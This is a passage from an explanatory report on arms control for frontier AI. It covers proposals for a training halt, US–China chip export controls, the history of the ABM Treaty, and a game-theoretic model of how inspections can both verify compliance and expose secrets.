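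Supporters of a halt often cite expert opinion. In a 2023 survey quoted by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. These figures are guesses, and most of the survey's respondents did not put the chance as high as 10%. But Amodei runs a company that builds these systems, so he has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, unless he thinks the warning makes his products seem powerful.

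Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk would be unacceptable, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much smaller risks. Sceptics can reply that a halt has costs too, including delayed medicines and slower economic growth. Suppose these costs come to $500 billion a year, and a catastrophe would do $200 trillion of damage, as assumed earlier. A halt would then have to lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points to break even. A 10% risk spread over twenty years is about 0.5% a year, so a halt would have to remove half of it. If the yearly risk were only 0.1%, even a halt that worked perfectly would not be worthwhile. The required reduction is much smaller for anyone who thinks extinction far worse than a $200 trillion loss.

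Scher and colleagues argue that waiting for stronger evidence makes a halt harder. Once a model exists that is dangerous to use, governments have to monitor how people use chips as well as how they train models. *The Closing Window* adds that they would also have to monitor any small group of chips able to run it. The same problem arises once AI can do much of the work of AI research. According to the July statement, leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, so MIRI's draft, written in 2025, may soon need much more intrusive controls than it contains.

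Sceptics also say that people learn to make technology safe by using it, and that a pause would weaken defences against misuse. The draft partly answers this objection by keeping today's models in use and allowing exceptions for safety tests. But researchers could not study how more advanced systems fail, because those systems would not exist. Scher and colleagues accept this limitation because a failure of superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it.

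In the collection that contains Fearon's essay, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before advanced AI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have. A faster and more open race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that racing makes companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument counts against a halt only if the halt leaves governments uncertain about each other's work. The inspections MIRI proposes would reduce that uncertainty, while an unverified halt could increase it.

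Finally, an agreement meant to prevent unchecked power could also create it. MIRI's draft would give two governments a veto over large-scale AI training worldwide and have officials track AI researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but consider this less dangerous than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence. Readers who expect superintelligence soon may agree, but those who doubt it is possible would see certain harm from the surveillance and no real benefit.

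## The case for keeping a lead

A worldwide halt to frontier training would stop the United States as well as China, so the United States could not extend its lead. Some critics of AI agreements think this would make war more likely. They believe that some states are readier than others to start a war, and that peace depends on the more peaceful states being stronger. If they are right, the lead lowers p in the formula, and an agreement is good only if it preserves that lead.

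### Three theories of why wars start

People who disagree about the aims of arms control often disagree about the causes of war. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes, each of which rests on a different cause:

| Purpose | What causes war | What an agreement should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Groups that promote weapons and war, such as arms companies | Reduce arsenals and weaken these groups |
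| Stability | Weapons that reward attacking first | Limit those weapons and allow ones that help defenders |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep peaceful states stronger than aggressive ones |

Schelling and Halperin wrote mainly about stability. A supporter of stability would want to limit a dangerous weapon permanently, whoever owned it. Supporters of advantage care more about who owns the weapon, and see a treaty as a temporary tool that a state can drop once the treaty no longer helps it.

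A lead might prevent war through deterrence. Suppose a government would gain 100 by winning a war and lose 50 by losing one. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above one in three. If its rival's lead reduces that chance from 40% to 25%, it stays at peace. But the rival now has a 75% chance of winning, so if it had the same ambitions, it would have an even stronger reason to attack. A lead therefore prevents war only if the leader does not want one.

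Scholars disagree about which states are especially prone to war. Maurer notes that Cold War critics described both superpowers this way and called them ideologically driven. Researchers also dispute how much a military edge adds to deterrence, and some think even a small nuclear arsenal is enough to deter an attack. If they are right, an American lead in AI would do little to prevent a war with China, because both countries already have nuclear weapons.

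### The argument against a treaty with China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue for American advantage. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They start from the premise that Washington and Beijing have incompatible goals, since the two want different world orders and China is planning for an invasion of Taiwan. An AI treaty would not resolve that conflict, so they expect China to join one only if joining gives it an advantage.

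Supporters of keeping a lead also expect China to cheat on a treaty. American courts and agencies would enforce it against American companies, but the Chinese Communist Party could prevent its enforcement in China. Even if both countries complied, the treaty might favour China, because China is behind and a general slowdown would help it catch up.

To separate these two worries, suppose the United States puts 100 units of effort into frontier AI and China puts in 60. A treaty that capped both at 50 would erase the American lead even if both complied. If only the United States complied, China would lead by 60 to 50. Halving each side's effort, to 50 and 30, would preserve the ratio, as the Washington Naval Treaty did when it allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage in capital ships. China would then not catch up if both complied, but it would still overtake the United States if it secretly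 stayed at 60.

Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could not catch misuse of an AI model, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, leaving them nothing to count. They would instead deny China what it needs to build advanced AI, including chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people. The United States and its allies could do this without China's consent.

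Their historical evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but by their own account the other countries knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, so the failure was in enforcement, not detection. A government determined enough to keep chips from China for a decade might also be determined enough to punish a breach.

Denial also needs some of the monitoring that Dodge and Hochberg consider impossible, because officials have to know where chips go and who is using them. Both writers acknowledge large leaks. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. Denial still has one advantage over a treaty, because even a leaky export control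 hinders China somewhat, while a treaty that only the United States obeyed would restrict only the United States.

### The American position and the chip controls

President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to be careful". Treasury Secretary Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead, Reuters reported in The Straits Times. He saw no conflict between this competition and the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

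The administration does not go as far as Dodge and Hochberg would like. It lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, and they complain that its national security strategy treats China mainly as an economic challenge.

The United States has been tightening its controls on AI chips since October 2022, with some reversals, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies found a way around them by renting computers in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close this gap. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing limits. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the main changes:

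- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the final user is an American company and they report the sale.
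- Factories face tighter rules when they make advanced chips for designers from China and certain other countries.

The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considers these a less serious threat to national security.

The limit on computing power equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, which chips rarely sustain, that many could perform 10²⁴ operations, the amount above which MIRI's draft would ban training, in about 15 days. They could match the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. The rule would slow China down, but Chinese companies could still rent enough computing power to train models that MIRI would forbid,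 and the rule places no limit on training by American companies.

China did not agree to any of this, so the rule is not arms control in the sense used here. But it serves the same purpose as a treaty designed to preserve a lead, and Washington could adopt it without offering anything in return.

### China's position

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked it to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries said the rule went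 against what the two countries' leaders had agreed.

China says it wants cooperation on AI. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg summarise its proposals as international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that on 19 November 2026 Xi again called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation.

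Dodge and Hochberg see these proposals as an attempt to slow the leader and obtain its technology. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a country that is behind would benefit from both. But a government sincerely worried about AI accidents might make the same proposals. China's willingness to accept limits on its own companies, and to let others verify compliance, would be better evidence of its motives than its choice of words.

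China's complaint also has some support. Morrison Foerster, an international law firm, describes the controls as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes. Limiting both may be unavoidable, since they use the same chips. Even controls aimed only at China's military would also hold back Chinese hospitals and software companies.

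### How long a lead lasts

The value of a lead depends partly on how long it lasts, and estimates differ because some measure the lead in chips and others the lead in AI models. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips. MIRI's researchers estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up with American AI models if the United States paused. The gap in models can be much shorter than the gap in chips because companies can rent or smuggle chips and copy others' work. Dodge and Hochberg say DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models.

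They expect the West's control over key inputs such as chips to have a half-life of five to ten years, which would leave between a quarter and a half of the advantage after ten years. They think good policy could achieve a ten-year half-life, and that without such policy the advantage would disappear much sooner. According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this estimate, which is best treated as a rough guess.

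Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting overseas and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If the United States cut off all of this, about 40% of the total, and China's computing power would otherwise double every year, China would be set back by about nine months. Imperfect enforcement would shorten the delay. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a former OpenAI researcher's claim that four Chinese companies had already used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China, to develop their latest models.

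The controls may also encourage China to make better chips. The Business Times reports that on the day after the announcement, shares in the AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% at their lowest, while the chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9%. Investors seemed to expect that Chinese AI companies would have less computing power for now and that demand for Chinese chips would grow later. One day's trading is weak evidence, but Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chips.

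A nine-month delay could be decisive if superintelligence is about to arrive and gives its first owner an overwhelming advantage. If the two countries compete for decades, the delay matters much less, and a stronger Chinese chip industry might eventually cancel it out.

### Whether to lock in limits while ahead

A leader that expects its rival to catch up should want to freeze the current balance, while one that expects to pull further ahead should wait. The rival's interests are the opposite, so if both governments make the same forecast, one of them will refuse a freeze unless it gets something else in return.

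Maurer describes several ways in which a state might accept a treaty that favours its rival. It might be deceived, or its leader might need a diplomatic success at home. The two sides might expect different futures, with each thinking that time favours it. Each side might also gain a different advantage. In 1922, for example, Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet, but the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. That promise made Japan stronger in its own region, though the arrangement did not last.

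China might also want concessions in return for staying behind, and it can use its critical minerals to bargain for them. According to The Business Times, the two governments had a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China supplied it with these minerals. American officials were already complaining about late and small shipments of rare earth magnets. The new rule put this understanding at risk, so preserving a lead in AI may cause shortages in other industries. A rival that expects to fall permanently behind might even consider attacking first.

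Dodge and Hochberg estimate that the chip advantage will halve within five to ten years. Taken alone, that is a reason to lock in limits soon, but they reject doing so because they think China would cheat. Their case therefore depends more on that prediction than on the size of the lead. Someone who shared their view of China but thought cheating was easy to detect could still want a treaty.

### How the ABM Treaty won opposing backers

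States can also sign a treaty when its supporters disagree about what it is for. Maurer shows how this happened with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In President Richard Nixon's administration, Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought missile defences upset the nuclear balance and wanted to ban them. But Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would produce far better defences than the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 Laird proposed a system called Safeguard, with twelve main sites.

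In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, which survived only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for just two sites in the near future, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low number. Smith and Rogers wanted low limits for the sake of stability, so both camps could support the same American offer in April 1970. The Soviet Union accepted the principle immediately.

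Laird and Packard had second thoughts when Congress seemed willing to pay for more sites. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. It later proposed a network of thousands of small interceptors around American missile silos, while the Soviet Union would keep only its one site near Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equality, and the treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one.

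The final text still gave Laird and his allies much of what they wanted. It allowed research on new kinds of defence and some testing of existing ones, and let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep the option of building better defences later.

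Supporters of stability saw the treaty as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, and supporters of advantage saw it as a way to hold the Soviet Union back while American engineers improved their own technology. In the 1980s it gained a third group of backers, who wanted nuclear disarmament and thought neither side would make deep cuts in its missiles if the other could build large defences.

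As missile defence technology improved, those who had supported the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for the sake of stability began to disagree with those who had supported it to preserve an American advantage. President Ronald Reagan's administration argued that the treaty allowed tests of some new defences, but the defences were not ready. By the late 1990s many supporters of American advantage thought the technology was ready, and smaller countries' missiles had given them a new reason to build defences. The Clinton administration asked Russia to change the treaty, and Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw. Supporters of stability saw this as a betrayal, while supporters of American advantage thought the treaty had already served its purpose.

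This history is good evidence that one government can support a treaty for conflicting reasons. It is weaker evidence about Soviet motives, because few documents on them are available. It also suggests that supporters of an American lead might demand from an AI treaty what Laird's camp secured in 1972, which was the freedom to do research and an easy exit. The rules on research and withdrawal in MIRI's draft would make breakout harder, but they would take away both.

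## Why proving compliance can endanger a state

Most of the agreements discussed so far would require each side to check that the other complies, but access that proves compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival can exploit. This is the transparency–security trade-off. For example, an inspector who visits an air base to look for banned missiles may also learn where the radar is and how many of the aircraft can fly, which makes the host easier to attack even if it has kept to the agreement.

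Coe and Vaynman consider this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control. Arms control agreements are rare; Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 since 1713, or fewer than one a year. The usual explanation, fear of cheating, doesn't explain why countries that mean to comply so seldom dispel that fear by letting their rivals look wherever they like.

### A model of arming and monitoring

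In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could build a new weapon and state A wants to prevent it. The two states dispute a prize, such as income from a sea, that is worth 1 in every period. A begins each period by either starting a conflict or offering B a share of the prize. Conflict includes war, sanctions and an arms build-up by A, all of which are costly ways to hold B back. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it then secretly chooses whether to try to arm.

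Without a deal, B tries to arm to get a larger share, and A may start a conflict before B succeeds. In a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it a better share in return. The deal has to meet two conditions:

- A must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B prefers to comply.
- A must not learn so much about B that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep its side of the deal.

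### Deals without inspectors

A can watch B without permission, using satellites, spies and intercepted messages. B then reveals nothing extra by joining a deal, so only the condition on cheating matters. A deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where

- δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one,
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period,
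- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded,
- S is the total value that the deal saves for both sides,
- k is what the attempt costs B,
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, and
- V is what B gets if the deal collapses.

This is the full form of the earlier condition for agreements that save money. The cheater's expected loss is on the left and its expected gain is on the right, with future periods discounted.

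Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, W = 7, V = 3 and S = 1. With this discounting, the prize is worth 10 over all periods. Without a deal the two states would fight, which would leave A with 6 and B with 3 and destroy the remaining 1. B's gain from cheating would be −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3) = 0.62, and its expected loss would be 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1 = 0.18 + 0.72τ. B therefore complies only if τ is at least 0.44 ÷ 0.72, so A needs at least about a 61% chance of detecting an attempt in each period.

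The required chance rises if B can arm faster or would gain more from the weapon, and it is harder to reach when the weapon resembles something civilian. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar military value, because only warships are large and look different from their civilian counterparts.

### How inspections can undo a deal

Suppose A's satellites and spies would detect only 40% of attempts. B could make up the difference by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. This result assumes that B cannot get far in one period before A reacts. In the example, if B had more than about a 28% chance of succeeding within a period, even certain detection would not deter it.

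Real inspectors learn other things as well. Suppose each extra 10 percentage points of detection raises what A could expect from a conflict by 0.1, at B's expense. Inspections that lift detection to 70% then raise A's conflict value from 6 to 6.3. A will keep the deal only if it gets at least 6.3, so B can get at most 3.7 from the next period onwards, which is worth 0.9 × 3.7 = 3.33 today.

B could instead expel the inspectors and start arming openly. Doing so would lower its payoff by 0.1 now and give it a 20% chance of 7 and an 80% chance of 3 in the next period, an average of 3.8. That average is worth 3.42 today, or 3.32 after subtracting the 0.1. B narrowly prefers to stay.

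Now suppose A insists on inspections that detect 90% of attempts. Its conflict value rises to 6.5, which leaves B at most 3.5, worth 3.15 today. B does better by leaving, so the stricter inspections destroy the deal. Coe and Vaynman's general condition is

1 + δZ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

where Z is what A could expect from a conflict while B is open to inspection. The 1 at the start is the current period's prize, which the two states have already divided. With these numbers, Z can be at most about 6.31.

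Inspections also make secret cheating more tempting, because B has less to lose when A demands a larger share. The required detection rate therefore rises as inspectors learn more. How much they learn determines whether any level of inspection can work:

| A's gain in conflict from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter secret cheating | Highest detection B can safely allow | Result |
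|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64% | 100% | Many possible deals |
| 0.10 | 68% | 71% | A narrow range |
| 0.15 | 74% | 61% | No deal |

The online appendix by Coe and Vaynman extends the model to two states that can both arm. A severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal. The model assumes that A never accuses B falsely, and frequent false alarms would make deals even harder to reach.

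### Iraq and the inspectors

Between the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion, the United States kept demanding more access to Iraq's weapons sites, and Iraq kept obstructing that access. Yet Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein mainly feared for his own safety. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these, and in captured recordings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior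 American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

The recordings are strong evidence that the regime saw the trade-off. But the model assumes that both sides know how dangerous inspections are to the host, and Washington largely did not. Some of the failure therefore came from a misunderstanding, which the model leaves out. The Americans also had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden much of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, but that is harder to establish, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have invaded anyway.

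### Warships, aircraft and empty storerooms

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship "from one source or another". Armies and air forces were harder to watch. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers.

Inspectors could have checked limits on these forces, as they had in Germany after the First World War. British and French officials thought that system had worked. But in 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Fears like these help explain why the talks on land and air forces failed.

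This case gives good support to the model's account of which weapons states chose to limit. Coe and Vaynman also looked for evidence that states instead limited the weapons they considered most offensive, and found little in the records. But British ministers worried about an ally as well as enemies. Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and inspections might have shown the French that the promise was hollow. In the model, by contrast, the harm comes from a rival that uses what it learns to fight better.

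### The superpowers' missiles

In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that thorough inspections would reduce Soviet concealment but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The clearest test of this trade-off came in the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could easily miss the mobile launchers that carried these missiles, so the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time.

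American officials then realised they would have to accept the same inspections at home. Some called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to visit a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

A narrower problem was that one Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, and opening every canister to tell them apart would have exposed details of the permitted one. American engineers devised an X-ray sensor for the factory's exit that measured only the second stage, where the missiles differed. The sensor made the inspections much safer, and the two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

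Mikhail Gorbachev's government had also decided that its generals opposed inspections largely to hide disorder in the army. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame". Vaynman's book also argues that political change on both sides left each unsure whether the other still intended to cheat, which made a closely monitored deal worth the risk. The case shows that negotiators cared about the trade-off, but it cannot show how much the trade-off mattered compared with the change in Soviet politics.

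Better satellites may not fully explain the success of the 1972 missile talks either. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give more weight to Soviet missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched both from similar pads, but by the end of the decade it was putting the missiles in silos. The Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to reject the similar American proposal of 1964, since a freeze then would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States.

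The three cases are important because their arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, so the cases do not show how often the trade-off was decisive elsewhere.

### Where AI stands among other technologies

Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to predict how severe the trade-off will be. One is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else they will see. The researchers applied both to 24 military technologies:

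| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships: states relied on their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology: almost no agreements |

States tolerate nuclear inspectors because a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. Limits on a technology can become harder to verify as its uses multiply. Early satellites had few uses, and American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the 1980s satellites served armies, shipping companies and surveyors, and a spacecraft that could dock with satellites to repair them could also sabotage them. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

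The only agreement in the hardest group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into this group too. Any sign that a system is military may lie deep in its code, and a government that revealed the code could expose other weapons or commercial products. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of which AI systems they possess. A ban on AI attacks against nuclear command systems, for example, would not require anyone to inspect software. But other states could respond only after the damage was done, which may be too late if the danger is loss of control.

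This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies. It is also more convincing for some kinds of AI than others. Software that lets a drone choose targets is easy to hide, but a large training run is harder to hide because it needs a building full of chips and a lot of power. Inspecting that building is difficult mostly because inspectors would see other work too, since the same chips may also serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

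A broader limit can make inspection easier. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have spared inspectors from telling army lorries from civilian ones. The cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous. A cap on all large training runs spares inspectors from judging whether a model is military, but it also stops harmless runs.

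### Better analysis helps spies too

AI might ease the problem by getting more out of satellite images and computer records, but Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that it may also make the problem worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Software that detects undeclared runs could also reveal, from the same records, how often a company runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. A rival could store the records and analyse them again years later with better tools.

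In the numerical example, the deal just held with 70% detection and A's conflict value at 6.3. Suppose new software raises detection to 80% but also tells A enough to raise its conflict value to 6.4. Secret cheating becomes harder, but B would now leave the deal. Suppose instead that B withholds records until A's conflict value falls to 6.2 and detection falls to 60%. The deal then fails because detection is below the roughly 66% needed to deter secret cheating.

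Daley thinks domestic politics would keep this cycle going, because opponents can treat any remaining doubt as proof that an agreement is unverifiable and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than findings from seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

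The deal would become safer if the new software raised detection to 80% without revealing anything else to A. The X-ray sensor of the 1980s did roughly this. Daley wants monitoring that separates proof of compliance from other secrets and lets the inspected country verify what the inspectors collected and kept, but he calls it a conjecture that such monitoring could work for frontier AI against a determined state.

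### Whether imperfect checking is enough

Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but think that one limited to superintelligence could succeed. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which should make it recognisable. Nothing in the economy depends on superintelligence yet, so inspectors should see few unrelated secrets, especially if governments keep the largest training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI.

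The weak point is that companies also train commercial models in very large data centres, so inspectors would still see valuable work there. A run intended to produce superintelligence might also look like one for the next chatbot. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms made much smaller runs enough.

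Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of a race make imperfect checking tolerable. Their argument also works in Coe and Vaynman's model, where the risk of losing control can count as part of k, the cost of the attempt. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.4 in the example lowers the chance of detection needed without inspectors from 61% to about 19%. It also raises the limit on A's conflict value from 6.31 to 6.64, so B could tolerate inspections that reveal more.

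A government that expects to keep control of superintelligence, however, may think that the risk is small, so k stays at 0.1, and that success would raise W from 7 to 9. Even certain detection would not deter this government, because it would have a one-in-five chance of succeeding before anyone could respond. Coe and Vaynman's remarks on nuclear weapons suggest the same worry. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less when a country already has a hundred. A ban on superintelligence also sets the limit at zero, so it would probably need the closer monitoring of a complete ban.

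Imperfect checking is more likely to deter cheating that takes a long time to succeed. If the ambitious government had only a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, a 43% chance of detection would deter it. Setting the limit well below the point where AI becomes dangerous could make cheating take longer, because a cheater would have further to go after crossing the limit.

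## What verification and compliance would cost, agreement by agreement

An agreement that deters cheating may still not be worth signing if verification and compliance are too burdensome. Suppose inspectors visit a data centre to confirm that nobody has trained a forbidden model there. Verification means paying for their salaries and equipment, and it exposes a secret if they also learn when the army uses the building. Complying with the limit on training can mean losing military capability and civilian benefits, even if nobody checks. The army may be unable to build a better system for finding submarines, for example, and a drug company may be unable to train a model of how proteins behave.

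Coe and Vaynman include the danger of exposing secrets in their bargaining model but treat inspections as free. They justify this by calling inspectors' budgets "typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and conflict". That claim can be checked against the budgets of the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates.

### What inspectors cost today

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million covers the running costs of nuclear verification (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and checks that members destroy their stockpiles. Its members approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025).

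The two verification budgets come to about €205 million, or $246 million at an assumed rate of $1.20 to the euro. The world spends that much on its armed forces about every 45 minutes, based on SIPRI's figure for 2025. The IAEA is also seeking €159.4 million in voluntary contributions for work that its regular budget does not cover. Even if all of that went to verification, the total would be about 0.015% of the world's annual military spending.

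This comparison makes the inspectors' budgets look too small, because most military spending has nothing to do with nuclear or chemical weapons. It would be fairer to compare their budgets with the cost of the weapons they prevent, but nobody knows how many more countries would build such weapons without inspections. Still, if inspections deterred just one country from a nuclear programme costing $1 billion a year, they would save about four times what they cost.

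The inspectors' budgets also leave out much of the cost of detecting violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. Defectors revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Inspectors therefore depend partly on informants, satellites and intelligence services. Governments pay for these separately and would mostly keep them without any treaty.

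Coe and Vaynman's remark holds for these two inspectorates, but governments can be unwilling to pay even a cost they find negligible. The IAEA's members agreed to keep its budget at the 2025 level without adjusting for inflation, which gave it €51 million less over two years than it had originally proposed. Meanwhile, the agency was monitoring a record amount of nuclear material. The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Dividing the 2026 budget by that number of checks gives about €57,000 per check, including laboratories and headquarters. The EU said in May 2026 that the agency's legal duties would probably require more money.

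The OPCW has similar problems. Its budget pays for 210 inspections of the chemical industry in 2026, compared with 241 annually before the pandemic. India's statement to the other members, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), urged the organisation to return to 241 in 2027. The members approved the increase, but the 2027 budget is preliminary and 32 countries are behind on their payments. Each government pays its own share while every member benefits from the inspections, so each has a reason to let others pay. An AI inspectorate could be short of staff for the same reason, even if it cost little.

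### How many agreements have inspectors

Many arms control agreements have no inspectors at all. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden:

- an independent body has access and can confirm what states report,
- states report on themselves and nobody checks,
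- states can raise concerns with each other, but nothing binding follows, or
- there is no oversight.

Agreements with no oversight were the largest group, at nearly 40% of the total. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. New START, one of the two made in the 2010s, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Under this scheme, the US–Chinese incident channel would count as a way to raise concerns, and the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement would have no oversight.

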